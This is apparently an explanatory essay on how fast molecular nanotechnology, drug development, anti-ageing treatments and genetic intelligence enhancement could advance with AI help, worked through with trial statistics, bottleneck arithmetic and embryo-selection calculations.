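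DNA is easier to shape. Its strands pair up according to simple rules, so researchers can write sequences that fold into a planned structure. Drexler reported in 2006 that researchers could design and make a three-dimensional object of a million atoms in a working day. In 2018 a team in Munich built a DNA arm, about 25 nanometres long, that turned when they applied an electric field. Such structures could hold other molecules in place, and Drexler has suggested using them as frames for protein machinery. But DNA is soft, and the structures don't make the strands they are made of. The Munich arm can point in a chosen direction, but that is still far from carrying out a long series of different chemical reactions.

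Microscopes with extremely fine tips come closest to building things atom by atom. IBM researchers used one in 1989 to spell the company's name in xenon atoms, and others now use similar instruments to position phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum computers. But at one atom a second, placing the billion atoms in Drexler's replicator would take about 32 years. The microscopes also work mostly on flat surfaces, and they are large machines that can't make any of their own parts.

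Researchers disagree about the best route. Drexler and Jones both favour starting with biological materials, but Jones doubts that these would lead to the hard machines Drexler wants. The physicist Philip Moriarty preferred the microscopes, but expected them to work with only a limited range of materials.

Estimates of how long the rest will take also differ widely. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, told Open Philanthropy in about 2015 that it might take a decade to develop molecular manufacturing advanced enough to change society. That decade has passed, but they had assumed heavy investment and agreement on a method. In *My Critique of Drexler*, Hanson guessed that researchers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, which left one to three centuries. At a constant pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 years. He also complained that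 Drexler gave no reason to expect the technology to arrive suddenly, except that it would work quickly once complete. That is a little unfair to the 1986 book, which offered design-ahead as a reason. But design-ahead explains only why products might quickly follow the first assembler, not why the assembler itself would come soon.

### Whether AI could close the gap quickly

Hanson extrapolated from the speed of human researchers when he estimated that assemblers were centuries away. A reader of his critique objected that automated engineering would bring them sooner, as Drexler had expected in 1986. Much of the remaining work is designing molecules and predicting their behavior, which advanced AI might do far faster. AI could also run the automated factory that Hanson considered out of reach in 1999.

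AI's rapid progress on protein folding, a problem biochemists had failed to solve for decades, is an encouraging precedent. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years. Nobody has a comparable record of what happens when a machine pushes molecules together. Computer models based on quantum physics could supply some of the missing data, but someone would still have to check the models' predictions against real reactions.

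Suppose the remaining work would take people a hundred years, including ten for experiments and construction. By the formula for bottlenecks, AI that did everything else a hundred times faster would finish in about eleven years. If the physical work took only one of the hundred years, the AI would finish in about two. AI might also shorten the physical work by choosing better experiments and running many at once.

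Drexler's own plan also has a minimum generation time, because each set of molecular machines has to work before it can build the next. If ten generations were needed and each took two months to build and test, the project would take 20 months however quickly AI produced the designs. Nobody knows how many generations it would take, and a very capable AI might find a way to skip most of them.

Closing the gap within weeks would therefore require a very short route that existing laboratories could follow almost immediately. Closing it within a few years is easier to imagine, if AI becomes as capable as its developers hope and the list of reliable reactions is long enough. The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden advance was very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret project. But they had human researchers in mind, and an AI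 company with its own automated laboratory could complete many more stages before outsiders learned of the first.

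## How long a biological discovery takes to become a treatment

Biotechnology has an advantage over molecular nanotechnology because living cells are already working molecular machines, and researchers can read and increasingly rewrite their genetic instructions. But a medicine has to work inside a human body, and testing whether it does usually takes longer than designing it.

Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials and collects data on them. That covers only the stages in which people receive the treatment. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so testing hasn't become steadily faster as AI has improved.

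### From target to patient

A drug project usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes what the target does, then adjust it until it is strong enough, reaches the right tissue and lasts long enough in the blood. Researchers test the best version, called the candidate, on animals for toxic effects, then ask a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test it in people.

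| Stage | What happens | Usual length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Researchers choose a target and a candidate | 4 to 7 years | Very few compounds |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 people take the drug, mainly to test safety and dose | Months to a year | 47% |
| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | 1 to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients take it or an alternative | 2 to 4 years | 55% |
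| Review | Regulators check the evidence | About a year | 92% |

The pass rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which covers 2014 to 2023. Most of the durations come from IntuitionLabs, a software company, and are only approximate. Multiplying the last four pass rates gives the chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market:

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.067, or about 1 in 15

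Phase II has the lowest pass rate, because it is often the first real test of whether changing the target helps patients.

Other estimates are higher. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites a usual benchmark of 10 per cent, though it criticises the studies behind that figure for short time frames and biased methods. The estimates may differ partly because the studies count different things. Norstella counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate attempt, so a drug that fails against one cancer but works against another is recorded as both a failure and a success.

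Even at the longest durations in the table, the three trial phases add up to only seven years. Much of the remaining time passes between trials, while companies analyse results, raise money and make more of the drug. These gaps fell from 32 months in 2022 to 17 months in 2024, according to IQVIA's previous annual report, announced through Business Wire.

After approval, a manufacturer still has to produce every batch to the same standard, which can add months, and health services have to decide whether to pay for the treatment.

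### Why faster discovery isn't enough

Suppose a treatment takes four years to discover and seven years to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and leaves the trials alone, the total falls from 11 years to 7.4:

4/10 + 7 = 7.4 years

By the formula for bottlenecks, making discovery ten times faster would speed up the whole process about 1.5 times, from 11 years to 7.4. Instant discovery would save only another five months. Halving the trial time alone would cut the total to 7.5 years, almost as much as the tenfold improvement in discovery. Both changes together would cut it to 3.9 years.

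AI could also help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. If the Phase II pass rate doubled to 56 per cent and nothing else changed, about 2 in 15 drugs would reach the market instead of 1 in 15, but each would take as long as before.

Fewer failures save time when each attempt depends on the last. If two candidates fail one after the other, each after four years of testing, and researchers need the results to design a third, patients wait eight years longer than if the third had come first.

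### Delays set by biology, rules and money

Part of the delay depends on how quickly the disease changes. Psoriasis, which causes scaly patches of skin, can improve visibly within weeks, so a trial can measure a drug's effect after four months. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, breathing gets worse over months or years. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia may have to follow healthy people until enough of them fall ill.

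Researchers can sometimes get results sooner by measuring an early sign of later benefit, such as a change in the blood, but these signs can mislead. Novartis's pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol carrier that doctors associate with heart disease. In September 2026 Novartis announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. If a regulator had relied on the blood test alone, it could have approved the drug years earlier in the mistaken belief that it prevented them.

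The time needed to observe a drug's effects often makes up less of a trial's length than one might expect. In September 2026 the AI company Insilico Medicine began a Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug for pulmonary fibrosis. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites will each take part for 52 weeks, and that the study should finish at the end of 2029, about 39 months after it began. If every patient could start on the same day, the trial might take little more than a year.

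Recruiting patients faster is an obvious way to shorten clinical trials. The median trial took more than 16 months to enrol its patients in 2025, according to IQVIA. AI could search medical records for suitable people, draft applications to regulators and plan the next trial before the last one ends. Hospitals would still need staff to treat the volunteers, and patients would still have to agree to take part.

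A drug can fail to become a treatment because it wouldn't earn enough money. The AI critic Gary Marcus, citing a writer named Javorsky, gives the example of new antibiotics, which doctors have to use sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant. This leaves little revenue to pay for the trials. Marcus adds that companies may abandon a drug that works because its patent will soon expire. Government funding for the trials could solve both problems, but a better molecule wouldn't.

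### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known case for much faster medical progress is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He argued that powerful AI could bring about the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years of its creation. By powerful AI he meant millions of copies of a system that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and could direct laboratory experiments.

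His argument depends on a small number of very useful discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or altering living things. Examples include CRISPR, which edits genes, and the messenger RNA (mRNA) used in vaccines. He estimates that researchers make about one such discovery a year, and that these discoveries together drive more than half of progress in biology.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei says he thinks AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and many came from small projects that few people thought promising. Most also don't depend on one another, so more talented researchers could pursue hundreds at once.

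CRISPR is a weaker example of an avoidable delay than Amodei suggests. He writes that biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for editing. The researchers who noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 didn't know what they did. Experiments didn't show that they were part of a bacterial immune system until 2007, five years before the editing tool was developed. More talent might have solved the puzzle sooner, but for most of that period biologists didn't understand CRISPR well enough to see that it could be a tool.

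Amodei expects clinical trials to speed up as well, because he thinks much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The statistics support him. For a typical trial that compares two groups:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²

The effect size is the difference between the groups' average results, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A trial needs about 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect size of 0.1, but only 64 to detect one of 0.5.

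Safety testing is harder to speed up this way. If nobody in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 divided by the number of people who took the drug. Ruling out a side effect that harms one person in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to follow others. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but "very skeptical" of a hundred years of progress in one year. These views are compatible if there is a fixed delay before results arrive. For example, AI could run a thousand one-year experiments at once, but each would still take a year.

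Amodei's forecast also depends on trials becoming much shorter. At the present median of 10 years, a drug that entered testing on the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients only at the end of the period he forecasts. He assumes that a good drug could go through the whole process in about a year, which would allow time for several attempts.

### What his critics dispute

David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, told an interviewer that AI models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learned from human language (Fortune, 2026). That may be true of the models he had tried, but Amodei's argument is about a far more capable system.

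A more durable objection is that the data AI would need doesn't exist yet. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that cancer has no equivalent of the protein structures AlphaFold learned from, and that scientists have to produce the data they need "at the pace of natural aging". Michael Levitt, who shared a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, said in Shanghai that there are good models of atoms, electrons and proteins but none of patients.

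Amodei accepts that data are scarce, but he has in mind an AI that designs experiments and invents better instruments, whereas he says critics picture a tool for analysing other people's results. His reply answers the complaint that the data are poor, but not that they are slow to collect, because a better instrument still has to measure a process that may take years.

The dispute is about how often researchers will need to wait to see how a whole human body responds. Chinen, in *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?*, expects experiments that depend on one another to remain a bottleneck. He would change his mind if a computer model of a cell could accurately predict what a new drug does to molecules in a living body. Amodei also hopes for better cell models and simulations, so he would probably count that result as evidence too. Until a model can do this, five to ten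 years looks like an optimistic estimate for a century of medical progress, though a large acceleration is plausible.

Early attempts to predict trial results are interesting but inconclusive. The company BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were correct. It was wrong about pelacarsen, the drug that lowered lipoprotein(a) but did not prevent heart attacks. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11 per cent of the time.

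### Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that the usual timetable can be shortened. Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna and its partners in the US government settled the design of their vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than eleven months after the genome appeared. Full approval in the United States took until August 2021.

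The companies developing Covid-19 vaccines saved time mostly by overlapping the steps. They were still testing the vaccines in animals when human trials began. Pfizer and BioNTech combined Phases II and III in one trial, and regulators reviewed the data as they came in. Governments paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so a failure would have wasted a great deal of money.

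A Covid-19 vaccine was also unusually easy to test, because so many people were catching the disease. About 43,000 people joined the Pfizer trial, half of them in a placebo group. After a little over three months, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, a reduction of 95 per cent. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as long or ten times as many volunteers.

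Much of the science behind the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines already existed, so their eleven months of development followed at least fifteen years of work. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found a chemical change that stopped mRNA from provoking harmful inflammation. A drug that reached the market in 2018 showed that tiny particles of fat could carry RNA into human cells. Researchers studying the related coronavirus that causes MERS had also worked out how to hold its spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize.

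Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. Pfizer's vaccine needed two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half the volunteers. Approval in two months would therefore have meant relying on immune responses in the blood or deliberately infecting volunteers. Either might have saved many lives, but regulators would have had to accept more risk, even with a better-designed vaccine.

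Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in days without advanced AI. Larry Ellison, the chairman of the software company Oracle, has claimed that AI could help devise a cancer vaccine within 48 hours, but this would matter less than it seems because testing takes far longer than design. Moderna and Merck began testing a personalised vaccine for melanoma, a skin cancer, in people in 2017, and it succeeded in a major trial only in 2026.

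Delivering Covid vaccines took longer than approving them. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but in the poorest countries fewer than one in ten had. The process was fast but did not happen overnight, even in an emergency with governments competing to spend money.

### CRISPR and a treatment for one baby

In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues reported that they could direct CRISPR to cut DNA at a sequence they chose. Britain approved the first CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, in November 2023, more than eleven years later. It treats two inherited blood disorders, sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia.

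These diseases were good first targets. Doctors had known the cause of sickle cell disease for decades, and they could take the relevant cells out of the body, edit them and put them back. Doctors also knew that patients who kept making the fetal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had milder symptoms. Casgevy disables a genetic switch that normally turns the fetal form off. Of the 31 sickle cell patients whom the FDA could assess, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

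Because the effect was so large, a small trial was enough to show it. The first patient received the therapy in 2019, so human testing took about four years. Researchers spent the previous seven years making the edits accurate enough, choosing what to edit and learning to manufacture the cells. Casgevy is also hard to deliver, because patients need chemotherapy to clear their bone marrow, preparation takes months, and the American list price was $2.2 million.

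One treatment in 2025 took far less time to develop. KJ Muldoon, a baby in Philadelphia, had inherited a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and kills about half of the infants who have it. His doctors and their collaborators built a gene editor for his exact mutation in about six months, including tests in mice and monkeys. The FDA took a week to allow its use. He received his first dose in February 2025, before he was seven months old, and two more that spring. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine.

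The team could work this fast because they didn't have to prove that the treatment would help people in general. Risks that a healthy person would refuse may be reasonable for a dying child, and there was nobody to compare him with. The team also used existing parts. The type of editor dated from 2016, and fat particles like those in the Covid vaccines carried it to the liver, the easiest organ for them to reach.

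For the next patient, doctors could keep most of the treatment and change mainly the RNA strand that guides the editor to the mutation. If regulators accept evidence from one version as evidence for the others, treatments for hundreds of rare mutations could arrive within a few years. That would transform the lives of affected families, but Transformer notes that most people who grow old have more to fear from cancer, heart disease and dementia, which have no single molecular cause to correct.

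### Drugs that AI helped to design

Rentosertib shows how AI can speed up the early stages. Insilico used AI to find the target and design the molecule, and went from one to the other in 18 months. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) gives the usual time as three to four years. A Phase IIa trial found that lung function improved more at higher doses, which is promising, but the trial had only 71 patients. If the Phase III trial runs to schedule, it will take more than twice as long as the step that AI shortened.

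No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis that Takeda bought for $4 billion. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. Whether the drug counts as "AI-designed" is disputable, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with conventional physics-based simulations.

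Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two Phase III trials, 61 and 52 per cent of patients on zasocitinib improved by at least 90 per cent after 16 weeks, compared with 5 and 4 per cent on placebo. A few dozen patients would have been enough to detect a benefit that large, but Takeda's evidence comes from nearly 3,000, about the number needed to rule out a harm that affects one in 1,000.

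Zasocitinib also beat an approved drug, Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, in a direct comparison. After 16 weeks, more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. But other companies also have strong new psoriasis pills, so approval would give patients another good option and wouldn't change medicine much by itself.

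Other drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but it got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Across the industry, AI seems to help most in Phase I. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) puts the recent Phase I success rate of AI-assisted drugs from small companies at 75 per cent, well above that of similar companies that didn't use AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. If the Phase I success rate in the earlier calculation were 75 per cent instead of 47 per cent, about 1 drug in 9 would reach the market instead of 1 in 15.

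PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable figure for Phase II, with 45 per cent of drugs from AI-focused companies advancing, against 29 per cent across the industry. Roland's comparison is fairer because it matches companies by size and type, though both comparisons cover few drugs. Ren Feng, Insilico's chief scientific officer, says that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate overall.

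A plausible reason for this pattern is that most of the programmes in IQVIA's sample used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew. A better molecule is more likely to be safe and to reach the right tissue, which helps it pass Phase I, but it will still fail in Phase II if its target has little to do with the disease.

### Making old cells young

A treatment for ageing could be the most valuable in medicine, because ageing raises the risk of so many diseases. In June 2026 the Boston company Life Biosciences (2026) announced that it had given the first volunteer a treatment intended to make old cells behave like young ones. In *World-first*, Ledford (2026) describes the study as a landmark trial of cellular reprogramming.

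The treatment, ER-100, uses a disabled virus to carry three genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye. The patient takes an antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on. The genes make proteins that alter which of the cell's other genes are active, without changing its DNA sequence. Shinya Yamanaka showed in 2006 that these three proteins and a fourth could turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic one. Life Biosciences left out the fourth because it can promote cancer.

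The difficulty is switching the genes off in time. If they stay active too long, a nerve cell may lose its specialised identity and stop working, or begin to form a tumour. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that the researchers chose the eye partly because any harm should stay there. They plan to treat about 18 people.

In October 2026, twenty years after Yamanaka's discovery, Life Biosciences released results for the first three patients. All had glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. After 56 days none had had a serious side effect, and two could detect fainter light at 28 per cent or more of the points in a standard test. But the trial had no comparison group, and people often do better on this test with practice. The result is a good reason to try a higher dose but very weak evidence that anyone's cells became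 younger.

### What a drug against ageing would change at once

Amodei predicts a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He points out that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. He concedes that researchers might achieve the doubling within the five to ten years he forecasts without knowing it, since nobody would have had time to live that long. They would need a reliable measure of biological age to test treatments quickly.

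If a drug were strong enough to repair the damage of ageing, proving that it worked might not take long. About 2 per cent of 70-year-olds in rich countries die each year. In a trial of 5,000 of them, where half took a drug that halved their risk of death, there would be about 50 deaths in the placebo group after a year and 25 in the treated group. That difference would be hard to dismiss as chance, although doctors would still worry about later side effects.

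A drug that only slowed ageing would be much harder to test, because its effect would start at zero and build up over years. An adult's risk of death roughly doubles every eight years. If a drug halved the speed of ageing, that risk would rise by a factor of 1.4 over eight years instead of 2, leaving patients with a 29 per cent lower risk than untreated people of the same age.

Suppose researchers prove that the stronger drug works and, unrealistically, everyone in the world takes it on the same day, halving death rates at once. About 60 million of the world's 8.3 billion people now die each year, so after a year about 30 million more people would be alive than otherwise. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would make the population less than 0.4 per cent larger.

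The age structure would change more slowly still, because people would still age one year at a time. If the drug halved death rates at every age, the chance of surviving any given period would become the square root of what it was. Suppose 36 per cent of 80-year-olds now reach 90, and a sixteenth of those reach 100. With the drug, 60 per cent would reach 90, and a quarter of those would reach 100. The share of 80-year-olds who live to 100 would rise from about 2 per cent to 15 per cent, but those extra centenarians would take twenty years to appear.

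Some consequences could come sooner. Amodei expects longer, healthier lives to ease the strain on pensions by changing the ratio of workers to retired people. If people kept retiring at the same age, a life-extending drug would instead increase the strain by adding more pensioners every year. Governments could prevent that by raising the pension age long before the first generation of extra centenarians arrived.

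## Whether human enhancement could cause a rapid rise in intelligence

Biotechnology could also make researchers more intelligent. *The biological intelligence explosion*, an online essay, describes how this might lead to further gains. Genetic engineers find a way to make people more intelligent, and some of those people become better genetic engineers who find further improvements. The loop has the same form as the one in AI software, but each round would take longer because children have to grow up before they can do research, whereas a program can start work as soon as it is finished.

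### How long each round takes

In an online debate about whether biological intelligence could rise rapidly, one participant thought that childhood alone ruled it out, because each round of enhancement would take at least 12 years. There could be one great leap, if researchers learned to make much cleverer people without trial and error, but no rapid series of them. Another participant replied that enhanced people don't have to become parents for the process to continue, because other people can have the next generation of children. On this view, the relevant time is how long it takes a person, from birth, to think of an improvement that earlier researchers had missed.

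The reply is correct, but it saves very little time. The first participant had meant the same interval and considered 12 years optimistic. Most scientists are at least 25 before they do useful independent research, and at 25 years per round, four rounds would take a century. Very intelligent children might finish their education sooner, although another participant suspected that higher intelligence could require a longer childhood.

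Progress could continue between rounds of enhancement. Ordinary scientists would keep improving the methods, perhaps with help from AI, and clinics could offer each year's parents the latest ones. But enhanced researchers can't speed up this work until the first of them grow up.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

The most practical method today is to choose between embryos. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors combine eggs and sperm in a laboratory, often producing several embryos, and can test a few cells from each before the parents decide which to implant. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. A polygenic score adds up the variants an embryo carries, weighting each by how strongly it is linked to intelligence test results in large studies.

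If parents implant the embryo with the highest score instead of one picked at random, then on average:

expected gain = advantage of the best of *n* × spread among siblings × accuracy

The best of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points in the whole population but about 10.6 among siblings, because they resemble each other. Accuracy is the correlation between siblings' scores and their IQs, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

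In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gains from embryo selection before anyone had a good genetic score for predicting IQ. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This figure combines the spread of the embryos' IQs with the accuracy of the prediction, and implies an accuracy of about 0.71. Choosing the best of ten embryos would therefore gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, compares that gain to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one.

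The first usable scores were much less accurate. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ, an accuracy of about 0.21. They simulated the embryos of 500 couples and found that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos raised IQ by about 3 points on average, slightly less than the formula gives, and choosing from five raised it by about 2.5.

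In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a score that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have used an average embryo can expect to gain 7 points. Nucleus says its score explains about 19 per cent of the variation in ability between siblings, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.44.

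| Basis of the estimate | Accuracy | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.71 | 4.2 points | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| The score Karavani and colleagues used | 0.21 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Nucleus's claim, from Freedom Bunker | 0.44 | 2.6 points | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |

The best of 1,000 embryos is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. Karavani and colleagues, using a rougher formula, put the increase at 1.7-fold. Making the score more accurate helps more, because the gain rises in direct proportion to accuracy.

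### How far to trust the scores

A polygenic score can predict intelligence well in the general population for reasons that don't help parents choose between embryos. If some variants are more common in families that give their children a better education, part of the score's predictive power will come from the effect of the schooling. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same family, so that part can't help the couple choose between them. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the predictive power came from differences between families.

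Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, which should avoid this problem. But the siblings all had European ancestry. Their "IQ" came from a short reasoning test, so the company adjusted its result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. This correction is standard, and researchers at a competing company reached a similar accuracy with it, but they kept the details of their score secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

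Sceptics and companies disagree less about the average gain from embryo selection than their arguments suggest. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* harshly criticises the industry but calculates that selecting from ten embryos with an ideal polygenic score could add about 6 IQ points, one point less than Nucleus claims.

They disagree more about what to tell parents, whose one child may differ from the average. Even if Nucleus's accuracy figure is right, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to be the more intelligent only about 64 per cent of the time. Karavani and colleagues considered a couple of average intelligence who chose from ten embryos using a score nearly as good as Nucleus's. The child's expected IQ was 106, but there was about a one-in-four chance that it would be below 100. The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended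 that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify a couple's smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

The chosen embryo may also fail to implant. *PEStimate*, a model of screening for disease, is the first of its kind to account for this, and it shows that earlier models overestimated the benefits. The same must be true for intelligence. By Nucleus's figures, the average gain would be about 4.6 points instead of 7.1 if parents had to use the second-best of ten embryos.

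### How many children it would affect

In 2024, 2.8 per cent of American babies were conceived by IVF, according to Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026), and many couples get just two or three viable embryos per attempt. Even if every one of those babies had come from the embryo with the highest Nucleus score out of five, the average IQ of all babies born that year would have been only 0.15 points higher.

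Average IQ may be the wrong measure if science depends on exceptional people, because a small shift in the average has a much larger effect at the extremes. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. Among the selected babies, it would be about 1 in 240. But so few babies would be selected that the number born that year with an IQ above 145 would rise by only about 6 per cent. If every baby in the country gained 7 points, that number would more than quadruple, which might well speed up science starting about 25 years later.

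Parents may be more willing than this low uptake suggests. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of people in a study would screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But answering a survey is much easier than going through IVF, which requires hormone injections and surgery to collect the eggs.

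The law limits uptake too. Britain bans choosing embryos for intelligence or appearance. The United States allows it, but the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for fertility doctors, says nobody should use polygenic screening clinically yet.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years. Polygenic scores have improved in the twelve years since, but this gives little reason to revise their conclusion. Even a child born from an embryo selected in 2026 will not turn 25 until the early 2050s.

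### Several generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger effects if eggs and sperm could be made from stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell. Researchers could then take stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. *Iterated embryo selection* credits the idea in this form to Shulman, who described it in 2009. Each round might take about six months, and nobody would be born until the last one.

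If each round added 7 points, five rounds would add 35 points in two and a half years, whereas five ordinary generations would take more than a century. This is the only part of the biological loop that could run even roughly as fast as AI research.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because selection uses up the variation it depends on. The score would also become less reliable as the embryos became less like the people in the studies behind it. Some enthusiasts extrapolate to IQs of 300 or more, which is over 13 standard deviations above the average. Nobody has ever had an IQ that high, so there are no data on whether the variants' effects would still add up or what other effects they would have. Researchers would learn of a mistake in an early round only after the final children had grown up.

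Parents might also not want to use this method, because the child would be less closely related to them. The method needs many donors, since repeatedly crossing embryos from one couple would cause severe inbreeding.

Researchers have made working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice but not in humans. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* lists some of what they still need: better ways to mature human eggs in the laboratory, a clearer picture of the chemical marks that control which genes are active in a normal embryo, and a centre that would use these methods to breed monkeys and check that the offspring were healthy. Monkeys take several years to mature, so faster computers would not shorten that test much.

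Editing an embryo's DNA directly could replace some of the selection. *How to Make Superbabies* argues that editing scales far better than selection, because even a very intelligent person carries thousands of variants that slightly lower IQ. A hundred helpful edits should do roughly ten times as much as ten, whereas choosing from a hundred embryos is much less than ten times as good as choosing from ten. But editing requires knowing which variants cause the difference, while selection by genetic score can also use variants that merely tend to be inherited alongside them. Editing also introduces errors, and it would take hundreds of changes in an embryo that will become a person. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, had targeted one gene, and a court sent him to prison.

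### Testing a forecast of forty years or more

One 2025 estimate puts wide use of genetic enhancement 15 to 30 years away, assuming lab-grown eggs, cheap and reliable gene editing, far larger genetic studies and artificial wombs. The children would need at least 20 more years to grow up and contribute, and their discoveries would take a few years after that, so the whole process would take at least 40 to 50 years. If each child cost $100,000, about the current price of IVF and a surrogate, a trillion dollars would pay for ten million children a year.

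The lower figure of 15 years looks optimistic for wide use. Even Casgevy, which needed far simpler editing, took more than eleven years to be approved. Regulators would have good reason to watch the first children from lab-grown eggs for several years before allowing millions more. The price also leaves out the cost of raising and educating the children.

Wide use may not be necessary, though. At the same price, a thousand children would cost $100 million, and if each were as able as the best scientists alive, they could make a large difference to research. A determined government could skip the artificial wombs and accept risks that other countries would not. If it had its first thousand children in ten years and they started useful work at 20, the second round of improvement would begin after 30 years rather than 40, which is still gradual.

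The rise in intelligence could be dramatic when it came. A reader of *The biological intelligence explosion* pointed out that Einstein's brain was much like everybody else's, and that a planet full of Einsteins would make the future impossible to predict even if nobody ever became cleverer than he was. But the world would have about twenty years' notice, because people would see the enhanced children growing up.

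### Editing adult brains

A treatment that made adults more intelligent would remove this delay. Scientists could take it themselves and then start on the next version. *The biological intelligence explosion* describes it as plausible that doctors will be able to safely alter dozens or hundreds of genes in adults within a couple of decades.

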